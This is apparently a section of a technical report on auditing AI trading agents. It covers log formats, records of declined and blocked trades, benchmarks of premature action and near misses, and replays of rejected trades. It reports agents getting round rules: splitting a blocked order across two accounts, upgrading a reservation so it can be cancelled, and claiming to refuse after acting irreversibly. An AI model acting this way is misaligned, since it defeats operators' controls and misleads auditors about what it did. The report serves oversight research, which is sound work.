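The evidence for the framework comes from separate experiments on its parts. In one, Nian and colleagues tested a program they had built themselves, which intercepts tool calls before they run and records each call's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. They have not yet fully audited any deployed system, and they don't say what score is good enough.

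### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

The result about missing fields, which the first section stated in words, has a short proof. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires. Let R₁ to Rₙ be the sets of fields that the record preserves for the n steps that could bear on the rule. The record can decide the rule only if

F ⊆ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

which means that every required field appears in at least one of the steps. If a field in F is missing from all of them, the condition fails and the result is "undecidable".

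The invented agent must not buy within a day of a profit warning unless a person approves. Checking this rule requires four fields in the log: the company, the time of the order, the time of any profit warning about that company, and whether a person approved.

| Log | Missing fields | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The one line about A | Order time, warning time, approval | Undecidable |
| The same line with a time, plus 10,000 tool calls without their content | Warning time, approval | Undecidable |
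| The timed order and the news record above | Approval | Undecidable |
| The same, plus an entry showing that nobody approved the order | None | Violation |

In the last row, the order came 2 hours and 37 minutes after the warning. The final entry must explicitly record that the order had no approval. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell whether nobody approved it or the software never recorded approvals.

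One added field can make it possible to check several rules at once. Suppose that, besides its rule about profit warnings, the operator caps each purchase at $20,000 and requires a search for news on a company before buying its shares. A log of timed trades is enough to check only the cap. Adding the news record makes it possible to check the search requirement, and adding approvals as well makes it possible to check the rule about profit warnings.

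An auditor can sometimes find a missing field elsewhere. For example, a news archive would show when a profit warning was published. But no archive can show what a harness delivered to a model. If the log omits delivered output, an auditor can't check any rule that depends on what the model had received, such as "do not buy after receiving a profit warning", and these are the rules that matter most for ignored data.

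The proposition treats the list of required fields as fixed, which makes it stricter than ordinary logic. If the record shows that a person approved the purchase of A, the purchase complied, whatever the news was. But the formal definition still returns "undecidable" when the warning's time is missing. An operator can avoid this by listing the required fields separately for approved and unapproved orders.

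Later analysis cannot recover a missing field that left no trace anywhere. Nian and colleagues tested a method that plants statistical signals in the wording of each agent's output so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part of a text. It attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens correctly in groups of four to six agents. But the signals exist only in what the agents wrote, so the method cannot recover what they read and left out.

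### What current formats keep

Logs that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions can record most of the details of a read, but only if the operator opts in. The entry for a tool call has fields for the tool's name and the call identifier, with optional fields for the arguments and the result. The entry for a model call can include the input messages, which must be listed in the order the model received them. Each tool result in those messages includes its call identifier. If the operator turns on recording for both tool results and input messages, an auditor can look for the raw output in the tool entry and the delivered output in the next model entry, and match them by identifier.

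This works only if the monitoring software copies the result before the harness shortens it. The conventions describe the field as the result that the tool call returned, but do not specify when to copy it. They limit the field to successful calls and let toolmakers offer ways to filter or truncate the messages. For document searches, the conventions also include an optional list of results, but each entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score. To read a document from that list, the auditor needs a copy of the version that existed at the time of the search.

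For production systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting references in the trace. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces, but OpenTelemetry advises running the upload step whether or not a trace is in the sample, so the content of an unsampled run could still be available to auditors. OpenTelemetry plans to define a common way to write the references but has not yet done so.

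These details come from the version published before the conventions moved to their own repository, as announced in OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure software, says the new repository is still in development, content capture is still opt-in, and support varies by programming language. The standard is nevertheless spreading. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export for agents built on its developer platform in October 2026.

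Products that use the standard differ in what they can keep. For Claude Code, LangWatch, which makes monitoring software for AI applications, lists one switch that saves the raw text each tool call returned and another that saves the request and response of every model call, which include the text delivered to the model. An operator who wants to audit ignored data needs both. Even then, some reads leave no output in the tool entry. Web searches have produced output events only since version 2.1.283, and a search that Claude Code moves to the background produces none, even when its result arrives later. An auditor would have to look for that result in the later model requests. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, has trace entries for context assembly, the step that determines the form in which tool output reaches the model. It withholds the text of its logs unless the operator turns on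 content capture.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a very different design, a common format for agents' audit records that forbids raw inputs and outputs to protect privacy. It is an internet draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (a standards body), dated August 2026 and due to expire in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. A record of a tool call contains the tool's name and a hash of the arguments (a short fingerprint calculated from the text). A record of the response contains a hash of the response, the call's identifier and, optionally, the size in bytes.

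A hash lets an auditor check a copy of a text that someone else has kept, but the auditor cannot recover the text from the hash. For the news call, the hash would cover all 12 items together. An auditor who found the profit warning in a public archive would also need the other 11 items, in exactly the format that was hashed, to test whether the warning was among them. The draft also has an optional hash of the input for each action, which could be used to check what the model received, but it has the same limitation.

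The table compares the formats on the ten fields.

| Field | OpenTelemetry, default | OpenTelemetry, content turned on | Agent Audit Trail draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | If available | If available | Yes |
| Arguments | No | Yes | Hash |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source version | No | No | No |
| Raw output | No | Successful calls | Hash |
| Delivered output | No | Yes, unless filtered or cut | Optional hash of the input |
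| Delivery rule | No | No | No |
| Position in the context | No | From the order of messages | No |
| Model version | Requested name; answering name recommended | Same | Optional |
| Prompt version | No | Text of the instructions | Agent version; hash of the configuration recommended |

Only OpenTelemetry with content turned on keeps enough in its own records to reconstruct a read that led to no action. The Agent Audit Trail, like OpenTelemetry with its default settings, would show only that the news search took place. The Trail's hashes could also confirm the content if the operator had kept a copy. Sharif's draft requires operators who need raw data for debugging to store it in a separate system, linked by record identifier, but does not require them to keep any. An operator could therefore fully comply and still be unable to tell an auditor what the 12 items were.

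None of these formats has a standard field for the delivery rule or the source version, so operators have to add their own. The draft partly supports this, since software that follows it should preserve unknown fields in an entry's details. A harness could use these fields to store the rule's name and version and a separate hash of the delivered output. An auditor could then see that the harness had changed the text before the model received it, even without permission to read either version.

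## Recording decisions not to act

The harness can log every tool call, but an agent can decline a trade without making one. In the invented trading run, the log of reads would include the agent opening the filing about company B, but the entry would look the same if the agent had opened the filing for another reason, such as checking on shares it already owned. The harness has to create an event to record the decision.

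### Why a trade did not happen

A log may contain no purchase of B for any of five reasons. Four are kinds of rejected trade, and the fifth is that the agent never considered a trade.

| Kind | What happened | Trace without a special record | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | The model considered the trade and dropped it | At most a remark in the model's text | The model call and the reason the model gave |
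| Blocked | A fixed rule stopped the order | The tool call, and perhaps an error message | The rule, its version and the values it compared |
| Refused | A person turned down the trade | Often only an email or chat message | The person, their reason and the text of the request they saw |
| Venue-rejected | The exchange or broker turned down the order | The broker's rejection message | The order number and the broker's code and message |
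| Nothing considered | The agent finished its turn without a candidate | None | The start and end of the turn, and the assets the agent could have traded |

Each record of a rejected trade also needs the company, the direction (buy or sell), the size, the price and the time. Without the size and price, nobody can later calculate what the trade would have gained or lost. The record should also list the reads that were in the agent's context when it rejected the trade. If a later order repeats or changes the trade, that order should reference the original record.

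When an approval request expires because nobody answers it, logging it as "refused" would record a decision that nobody made, so the log needs a separate value for expired requests. If a broker fills 150 shares of a 400-share order and cancels the rest, only the 250 cancelled shares are a rejected trade.

The harness should not record a trade as declined based only on the model's output. Liu and colleagues describe "post-hoc abstention", in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then writes that it refused. Their benchmark therefore checks the log of tool calls as well as the agent's final message. A trading harness can apply a similar check by writing "declined" only if it sent no matching order to the broker.

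### Records for B and C

Here is a possible record for B. The agent read the filing in call-09 and decided in model call m8.

```json
{
  "event_id": "na-01",
  "kind": "declined",
  "candidate": {"company": "B", "side": "buy", "shares": 100, "price": 80.00},
  "decided_at": "2026-03-02T14:44:12Z",
  "decided_by": {"type": "model", "model_call": "m8"},
  "stated_reason": "Filing discloses a lawsuit with no estimate of the cost",
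  "evidence": ["call-07", "call-09"],
  "required_checks": {"news_search": "call-07", "latest_filing": "call-09"},
  "retry_of": null
}
```

The record for C contains a rule instead of a reason. Suppose the position limit is 300 shares of any one company per account.

```json
{
  "event_id": "na-02",
  "kind": "blocked",
  "candidate": {"company": "C", "side": "buy", "shares": 400, "price": 25.00},
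  "decided_at": "2026-03-02T14:45:30Z",
  "proposed_in": "m9",
  "decided_by": {"type": "rule", "name": "max_shares_per_company", "version": 5},
  "rule_inputs": {"account": "main", "held": 0, "ordered": 400, "limit": 300},
  "evidence": ["call-07"],
  "retry_of": null
}
```

Both records refer to call-07, the news search. By this point, the harness would have added lines for m8 and m9 to that search's record, showing that its results were still in the context.

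An auditor can recompute the block on C from the four rule inputs and confirm that version 5 of the rule worked as written. Nobody can recompute the decision on B, where the stated reason is only the model's own account. The auditor can still check that the agent read the filing before it decided and that the filing discloses a lawsuit.

The "rule_inputs" field also helps find faults in the rule. If the broker's statement showed that the agent already held 100 shares of C, a "held" value of 0 would mean the rule was using outdated figures.

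### Altered retries

After an order is blocked, an agent may try again with a different one. Suppose the invented agent manages two accounts and responds to the block on C by ordering 200 shares in each account.

| Time | Order for C | Result of the position limit | Log of executed trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:45:30 | 400 shares, main account | Blocked | No entry |
| 14:45:41 | 200 shares, main account | Passed | Bought 200 shares at $25 |
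| 14:45:43 | 200 shares, second account | Passed | Bought 200 shares at $25 |

The last column alone shows two purchases, both well under the limit. The full record shows that the agent bought the same 400 shares that the rule had blocked it from buying 13 seconds earlier. Whether this broke the operator's policy depends on whether the limit was meant to cover both accounts together. An auditor would have little reason to ask about that without a record of the blocked order.

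A retry can also be a proper correction. If the agent had ordered 300 shares after the block, it would have done what the rule intended. To make the two cases easy to compare, the harness should fill in the "retry_of" field itself, because the model may not describe its second order as a retry. The harness could, for example, fill it in on any order for the same company and direction within an hour of a block. Some of these links will join unrelated orders, and the auditor can discard those links.

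*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a workflow breaks the policy even though every step passes its own check. No component has failed, so a log of individual checks contains no error.

An agent can also get around a rule without being blocked first. *Soteria* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks with written company policies. A customer asked an airline's agent to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both. The airline's policy does not permit this workaround, but the agent received full credit because the cancellations were the benchmark's expected outcome.

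*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that removes an unauthorized call before it runs and tells the agent which step it missed. The system then stops intercepting calls until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the guidance can immediately repeat the call and carry it out. If the log omits the removed call, the repeated call looks like any other successful action.

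A lack of errors is weak evidence that an agent followed policy. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a low-cost agent on τ²-bench's airline tasks. In 78% of the failures they observed, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error, because the tools carried out any well-formed request whether or not the policy allowed it.

### Investigated non-action

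Investigated non-action means deciding not to act after making the checks needed to justify that decision. It is worth more than declining a trade without checking, because an agent that doesn't check may be right by luck. A log of trades will be the same in both cases.

An agent's caution can also hide faults elsewhere in a system. *PROBE* (2026) used an automated auditor to test whether a flight-booking agent followed its policies. The agent often searched for flights but rarely got as far as booking, changing or cancelling anything. This prevented some harmful changes, but the auditor could not find out whether the safeguards on those later steps worked.

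*From Evidence to Action* measured investigated non-action with SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases released in October 2026. The cases come from six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, it has to gather evidence with tools and then act or refrain:

- In 175 cases, the agent should not act. It succeeds only if it completes the required investigation and then takes no action.
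- In 131 cases, it should take exactly one action, after establishing all the required evidence.
- In 264 cases, it should take several actions, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones.

The agent cannot see which evidence a case requires. Cases that call for no action need 5.6 specific reads on average, and some need as many as 15.

A program scores each run with an Evidence Ledger, which is a list of the facts established so far. The ledger links each fact to the tool result it came from and to the thing it describes. If an agent reads that one charge was for $49.99, the ledger does not treat the amount of a second charge as established, even if the two amounts are equal. For an action *a* with a set of requirements *R(a)*, the test is:

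Supported(*a*) ⟺ every *r* in *R(a)* is established before *a*

The program scores actions without using a language model or looking at the agent's reasoning. Reviewers checked its verdicts on 300 actions from real runs and disagreed with 3 of the 150 "supported" verdicts and 2 of the 150 "unsupported" ones. The ledger records what an agent had established before it acted, but not what the model relied on. In separate experiments, the researchers withheld evidence to see whether the agents' behaviour changed.

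The benchmark covers ten model-harness pairings. Each of the five models ran in the harness associated with its family and in a shared one called Inspect. The first three numeric columns in the table cover the 175 cases where the agent should not act. The third is the sum of the first two and gives the minimum share of runs that ended without an action. The last column covers the 131 single-action cases and counts only runs in which the agent tried to act.

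| Model and harness | Investigated, then did not act | Stopped before completing the investigation | Took no action (at least) | Acted before the evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 63.4% | 34.9% | 98.3% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 58.9% | 37.1% | 96.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 65.7% | 29.7% | 95.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 59.4% | 35.4% | 94.8% | 50.4% |
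| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 49.1% | 35.4% | 84.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 56.0% | 25.7% | 81.7% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 72.6% | 21.7% | 94.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 67.4% | 28.0% | 95.4% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 34.3% | 62.9% | 97.2% | 66.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 44.0% | 49.1% | 93.1% | 46.3% |

A log of actions alone would make these agents look much better than they were. GLM-5.2 in ZCode correctly took no action in at least 97.2% of the runs, but in almost two-thirds of those it had not finished the investigation. Judged only on its actions, it would rank above Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code, which completed the investigation more than twice as often.

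Agents usually acted correctly once they had the evidence. When they completed the investigation before first trying to act, nine of the ten pairings succeeded in 93.2% to 100% of single-action runs, and the tenth in 83.3%. Three pairings were also good at judging an action when someone else had gathered the evidence. On 100 cases with a permitted action, they recognized it as permitted 95% to 99% of the time, but completed the same cases themselves only 28% to 52% of the time.

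Changing the harness can replace premature actions with failures to act. On the single-action cases, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of runs in ZCode and 29% in Inspect. But it never acted in 1% of runs in ZCode and 37% in Inspect, so its overall success rate hardly changed. An operator who counted only wrong actions would conclude that Inspect had made the agent much more reliable.

To apply this test to trades, an operator must list the reads each decision requires, including a decision not to buy. The "required_checks" field in B's record holds the result. People can largely agree on such lists. When pairs of annotators judged whether 813 of the benchmark's requirements were necessary, they agreed in 93% of cases.

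### Near misses

An agent can also skip a check, act, and turn out to be right. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near miss or latent failure. In one of their examples, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and mentions having made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent cancels without looking up the date. It would do the same for a customer who lied, but if this customer told the truth, the outcome is correct and the database doesn't show that the agent skipped the check.

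To find near misses, Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, a system that turns a written policy into small programs that check each action. Their method works in three steps:

1. It finds each tool call in the trajectory that changed the database.
2. It runs the matching policy check to find out which facts the check has to look up.
3. It searches the earlier part of the trajectory for a read that could have supplied each fact.

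Several reads may supply the same fact. For example, an agent can learn that a flight is available from a status lookup or a list of flights on that route. If RO is the set of reads that could supply a required fact, the call is a near miss when the agent has made none of these reads before it. Customers' own statements do not count as reads.

Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, with four attempts at each task. Near misses occurred in 4.0% to 8.5% of all runs. Many runs changed nothing in the database and so could not contain a near miss; among the rest, the rate was 8.4% to 17.3%. The check that agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was available before they moved a passenger to it.

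GPT-5-chat broke the policy in 12.0% of runs, the lowest share of the six models, but had the highest near-miss rate. An operator who compared only violation rates would have chosen the model that most often avoided violations by luck.

The method depends on the quality of the generated code. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. In those runs, search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every near miss with no false alarms, but most of the near misses reported by GPT-5.1-Codex's code were false. The method also cannot detect near misses involving a rule that ToolGuard failed to translate.

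Newer models still skip checks. With every pairing in SafeActBench, the agent tried to act before the evidence was complete in at least 37% of the single-action runs where it tried to act at all.

Even if the log shows that the agent read the required data, the agent may have ignored it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents long policy documents to follow, lists four common patterns of failure, including skipping a check and assuming it passed, and running a check but ignoring the result. A search for missing reads finds only the skipped checks.

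### Three designs that record non-action

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for trading agents, requires a justification even when the agent does nothing. Five models traded simulated money at live market prices for about 30 days in April and May 2026. Every four hours, each agent began a decision round in which it could gather information and make any number of trades, or none. The agent had to end the round with a fixed closing token, so the log shows where a round without trades began and ended, and a reader can tell a decision to hold from a crash.

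In one version of the benchmark, the agents also had to follow a set of trading rules. Before trading, an agent had to list each rule it had checked and mark it as passed, failed or adjusted for. If it decided to hold, it had to give the same full list and explain why holding was the best choice that complied with the rules. A language model then graded the agent's account and was told to judge holds by the same standards as trades.

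The rules also took points from an agent that held for two or more rounds in a row, unless the market was exceptionally quiet or every possible trade would have broken a stricter rule. This makes long inactivity visible, but it also gives the agent an incentive to trade just to avoid the penalty. An operator who copies the rule should check for such trades.

Zhao and colleagues scored compliance and explanation separately, and the two scores sometimes diverged. On scales from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.847 for following the rules but 0.623 for identifying the relevant rules and handling conflicts between them in its written account. Many of its compliant decisions included little explicit checking, and some relied on wrong figures for its own holdings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.872 and 0.882 on the same two measures. So a required explanation gives an auditor something to check, but it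 can be wrong even when the decision followed the rules. LiveMACE's required list is also organized by rule rather than by candidate, so an agent could complete it without mentioning that it had considered buying B.

Agentic Redux, an agent architecture, records proposals instead of explanations. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) applies it to medical billing and the disclosure of security flaws. Ordinary agents in this design cannot change anything themselves, so they send proposals to a central component. The component works out the state that would result, tests it against a list of rules, and then approves the proposal, rejects it or passes it to a person.

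Each verdict adds one entry to a ledger that nobody can edit. The entry contains an identifier, the time, the verdict and the proposed action. If the component did not approve the action, the entry also contains the rule that failed and a message. Sterling proves that the ledger gains exactly one entry per verdict and none from any other step. In the invented run, the ledger would hold the blocked order for C and any smaller orders that followed, so anyone reading it could see that an altered retry came after a rejection.

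The ledger has three gaps for an audit of rejected trades. The component stops checking an order at the first rule it breaks, so the entry lists only that rule. The entry also has no field for the evidence that the proposing agent read. And an agent that decides not to propose anything leaves no entry, so the decision on B would be missing. An operator could close this last gap by requiring agents to submit "do not buy B" as a proposal.

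FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* is guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry. It asks firms to record, "when possible", the alternative decisions that an agent considered and why it rejected them. It also asks why the agent chose particular tools over others. FINOS scales these demands to the risk:

| Tier | Suggested use | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
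| 0 | Low-stakes work under human oversight | Basic security logs and a written reason for keeping so little |
| 1 | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Inputs, tool calls and results, without detailed reasoning |
| 2 | Regulated or customer-facing decisions | Also the agent's reasoning before each tool call, and alternatives where feasible |
| 3 | High-risk financial transactions and fully autonomous systems | Also the full context and protection against tampering |

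An autonomous trading agent would belong in tier 3. Even in that tier, a firm could log the agent's reasoning before every tool call and still not record the decision on B. The request for rejected alternatives covers B, but the guidance does not specify when an alternative counts as considered.

### When to write a record

A log of everything an agent does not do would be useless because the list would be endless. At any moment, the invented agent is not buying shares in thousands of other companies, in any quantity and at any price.

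The harness can avoid this by writing a record only after specific events:

- **An order fails.** The harness records every order that a rule, a person or the broker stops. It has already received the order, so this requires nothing from the model.
- **The agent researches a company and places no order.** If the agent opens a filing or requests a price for one company and the round ends without an order, the harness records this. It would catch B even if the model gave no reason.
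- **The model names a specific trade.** The harness can give the model one tool for both outcomes, so that it has to submit "buy" or "do not buy" with a company and a size. Declining then produces a tool call like any other.
- **A decision is due.** At the end of a scheduled round, or when the price of a holding passes a level set in advance, the harness records the outcome even if the agent did nothing.

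With these triggers, the number of records depends on how much the agent does, not on the number of actions it could have taken. Even a much broader rule would be manageable for some agents. LiveMACE's agents could trade 23 assets in six rounds a day, so logging a line for every asset in every round would produce 138 lines a day per agent.

The harness can detect failed orders, research without an order and missed decision times by itself. An auditor can rely less on the tool for declined trades, because it depends on the model to report what it considered. If the model weighs a trade only in reasoning that the provider hides, and reads nothing specific to the company involved, none of the triggers will identify the trade. The log should therefore describe such a round as "no candidate recorded" rather than "nothing considered".

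## What trading records reveal about omitted facts and rejected trades

Good records of what a trading agent read and which trades it rejected let an auditor compare the agent's stated reasons for a trade with the facts available at the time, and calculate what the rejected trades would have gained or lost.

### Facts missing from the reasons for a trade

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark, made the first kind of comparison for 13 models. Each model traded ten stocks from the Shanghai Stock Exchange's STAR Market with 1 million yuan of simulated money. Trading lasted 82 days, from March to June 2026, with three decision windows a day, for a total of 3,198 decisions across all the models. At the start of each window, the system froze the pool of news, company announcements and prices, so every model had access to the same material and nothing published later.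 In each window, a model could trade or hold, and it had to submit a report that cited its material and explained its decision.

The system saved each report, the orders, the responses to them, and the state of the account before and after. Eight checks then looked for gaps. Four compared the agent's reports and orders with the actual changes in the account, two examined the evidence for the trade, and two examined the agent's statements about its account and the consistency of successive trades.

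One of the two evidence checks looks for omitted facts. It works in three steps:

1. Annotators receive the name of the share, the time of the decision and the material saved at that time. They do not see the agent's report, the direction of the trade or any later prices. They list the facts that could affect a trading decision, whether favourable or unfavourable.
2. They freeze the list.
3. They read the report and check whether it dealt with each fact.

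A report passes if it weighs an unfavourable fact, offers another interpretation that the material supports, or explains why the fact does not change the decision. It fails if, for example, it cites revenue growth as a reason to buy and ignores large losses described in the same document. Freezing the list first reduces the hindsight problem that affected the study of 95 failed runs. Two of the paper's authors labelled the trades independently and agreed on this check for 97% of them. Two outside finance practitioners helped settle the disagreements.

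The main results cover 1,070 *trading points*, which are decision windows with at least one annotated trade. At 781 of them (72.99%), at least one of the eight checks found a gap. A gap is either a confirmed failure or undetermined, meaning that the saved records could not settle the matter. Evidence gaps were the most common, occurring at 66.73% of trading points; 63.36% had a confirmed evidence gap, and another 3.36% had only an undetermined one.

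The evidence gap rate overstates how often agents omitted facts, because it also counts invented or distorted citations. On the key-fact check alone, 613 of 1,384 trades (44.3%) had a gap, and 53 of those were undetermined. Even a confirmed omission does not prove that the agent ignored the fact. The annotators drew their list of key facts from the shared material, not from a log of what each agent opened, so the agent may never have fetched the fact. Or it may have considered the fact without mentioning it in the report. Only a record of the output delivered to the agent can rule out the possibility that it never fetched the fact.

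Models with higher returns did not necessarily have fewer of these gaps. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.84%, but had gaps at 68.3% of its trading points. GPT-5.2 had the lowest gap rate, 52.2%, and lost 1.43%.

Liu and colleagues also ran a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, through the same historical windows. It traded in 96 of them. It had no gaps in the checks on execution and account facts, but 41 of its trades (42.71%) had evidence gaps. GPT-6 Astra was tested on only ten historical cases and omitted key facts in two of them.

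GPT-5.1 never traded, so the trade-based audit excludes it. Only the four execution checks apply in windows without trades, so the benchmark cannot detect an agent that overlooked bad news about a share it owned and kept the share. About two-thirds of the 3,198 decisions contained no annotated trade. Across all decisions, the gap rate falls to 28.52%, largely because fewer checks apply. GPT-5.1's rate on this measure is zero, but that does not show it had good reasons to stay out of the market.

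### Replaying accounts without the flagged trades

To test whether the flagged trades affected returns, Liu and colleagues replayed each account without them. They kept the other trades at their original times and sizes, as far as the changed cash and holdings allowed. Removing the trades with evidence gaps raised the mean return of the 12 models that traded from 3.95% to 12.81%.

Removing trades at random also raised returns, so the increase from removing trades with poor reasons is not strong evidence that those trades lose money. The researchers repeated the random removal 1,000 times, matching the number of purchases and sales removed for each model.

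| Trades removed | Number | Change in mean return (percentage points) | Mean change when removed at random | Range of the middle 95% of random replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution gaps | 132 | +3.65 | +1.78 | −1.37 to +5.39 |
| Evidence gaps | 849 | +8.86 | +5.32 | −0.08 to +11.26 |
| Account or consistency gaps | 225 | +6.11 | +4.09 | +0.12 to +8.32 |
| Any gap | 948 | +7.65 | +4.89 | −0.89 to +11.11 |

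Removing 849 trades at random produced 60% of the gain from removing the 849 with evidence gaps, and all four audit results fall within the random range. Of the 849 trades, 563 were sales. Removing a sale leaves the agent holding the share for longer, which can raise the return whether or not the sale was well reasoned. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one risk-adjusted measure for the evidence filter, return relative to the largest fall in the account's value, was still unusual at the 5% level.

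Results for individual models depend heavily on a few holdings. Claude Opus 4.5's return fell from 10.84% to 2.04% when its trades with evidence gaps were removed. For GPT-6 Sol, removing 41 such trades raised the return from 4.85% to 38.28%. But 28 of the 41 were sales, and their removal prevented 22 other orders from going through, so only 33 of the original 96 trades remained. Removing only the 36 trades with confirmed gaps raised the return by 23.91 percentage points. A single semiconductor stock contributed 28.50 points, more than the whole gain.

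The replay cannot prove that omitting a fact made a trade worse, or that an agent would earn more if it stopped omitting facts. It keeps the agent's later orders fixed, but an agent that skipped a trade would have had a different account in the next window and might have made different decisions. Liu and colleagues also developed and tested the filters on the same trades, with one run per model over a single four-month period.

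### Why executed trades are a selected sample

A replay of this kind can only remove trades, because it starts from the executed ones. An operator checking whether an agent rejects the right trades also needs to know how the rejected ones would have performed. If every executed trade made money, the agent may have chosen well, or the whole market may have risen.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the same decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

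Lenders have the same problem because they do not observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They try to estimate this with methods called *reject inference*. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tests these methods on unusually good data. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 it accepted in the usual way.

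Judging a scoring model only on accepted loans can be very misleading. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, this method predicted that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid, known as reject inference, can also do harm. When the researchers trained models on Monedo's data, treating every rejected applicant as a bad risk gave the worst results of the ten methods they compared. Their own method gave the best results, but they describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

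Rejected trades are easier to check than rejected loans because a share has a market price whether or not the agent buys it, so an auditor can look up what happened next. But the record of the rejected trade is usually missing. In the invented run, nobody would know to look up B's price without a record that the agent had rejected it.

### Pricing the invented run

Suppose the operator always prices trades ten trading days after the decision. By then, A has fallen from $50 to $46, B has fallen from $80 to $72, and C has risen from $25 to $26.50. The agent has not tried again to buy C.

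| Company | Decision | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model bought 200 shares | 200 × ($46 − $50) | $800 loss |
| B | The model declined 100 shares | 100 × ($72 − $80) | $800 loss avoided |
| C | The position limit blocked 400 shares | 400 × ($26.50 − $25) | $600 gain forgone |

The log of executed trades contains one trade and an $800 loss. Someone who read only that log would probably blame the model. The rejected trades make it possible to compare what happened with other versions of the same day:

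| Version | Shares bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buy every candidate | A, B and C | −$1,000 |
| Follow the model without the position limit | A and C | −$200 |
| Follow the model with the position limit (what happened) | A | −$800 |

The model's decision to decline B was worth $800, the difference between the first two rows. The rule cost $600, the difference between the last two. Based on these prices, the model was right about B and C and wrong about A. If the operator replaced only the model, the rule would still block the next order like the one for C.

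A position limit is meant to prevent rare, large losses, so one order is not enough to condemn it. But the record does show how the rule works: it blocked the whole order for 400 shares, although the limit was 300. Cutting the order to 300 shares would have kept the holding within the limit and gained $450.

The operator has to choose the pricing date before knowing the prices. Otherwise, someone could pick the day on which the model or the rule looks best. Comparing each share with the market also helps. If the whole market fell by 10% over those ten days, any decision not to buy would have avoided a loss, so declining B is weak evidence of the model's skill.

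Over longer periods, a rule's effect can change sign. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) ran the same trading agent with and without a risk gate, which is software that cuts or blocks orders above set limits. The agent in these tests followed fixed signals and did not use a language model. In 120 synthetic markets, the gate lowered the total return by an average of 4.5 percentage points but reduced the largest fall in the account's value by 1.5 points. On real prices for the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ethereum from 2021 to 2026, the agent returned 13.6% with the gate and 7.5% without it. But in three of four overlapping two-year windows within that period, the agent earned more without the gate.

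### What the prices assume

The calculation for B and C assumes that the agent could have bought the shares at the recorded prices and that buying them would have affected nothing else. The table shows what changes if either assumption fails.

| Assumption | What changes in the invented run if it fails |
|---|---|
| Market impact: the order would not have moved the price | If buying 400 shares had raised the average price of C to $25.20, the forgone gain would be $520 |
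| Fees: trading is free | If each purchase and each sale cost $10, the forgone gain on C would be $580 and the avoided loss on B would be $820 |
| Liquidity: the whole order would have filled | If sellers had offered only 150 shares of C, the forgone gain would be $225 |
| Later cash: the trade would not have prevented another | An account with $20,000 could not have bought all three holdings, which cost $28,000 together |

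Impact and liquidity hardly matter for a small order in a heavily traded share, but they matter much more for large orders and long series of trades. In Xue's test on real prices, the agent returned 96.5% in a simulation with ideal execution and 13.6% in one with delays, partial fills and trading costs. In AStockArena, an extra cost of 0.2% of the price on each purchase and each sale reduced the mean return from 3.95% to 1.86%, and an extra cost of 0.5% turned it into a loss of 1.41%.

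Published results often leave these assumptions out. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems whose evaluations covered the full cycle from decision to market outcome. Transaction costs were reported for only 47 of the systems, and assumptions about how orders would execute were also reported for 47.

An auditor can't always add up the results of rejected trades, because doing so assumes the account would still have had enough cash for each one. Each trade might have been affordable alone, but making the first could have used up the money for the second. When there are many rejected trades, the auditor has to replay the whole account in time order. Even then, the agent might have made different later decisions if its holdings had been different.

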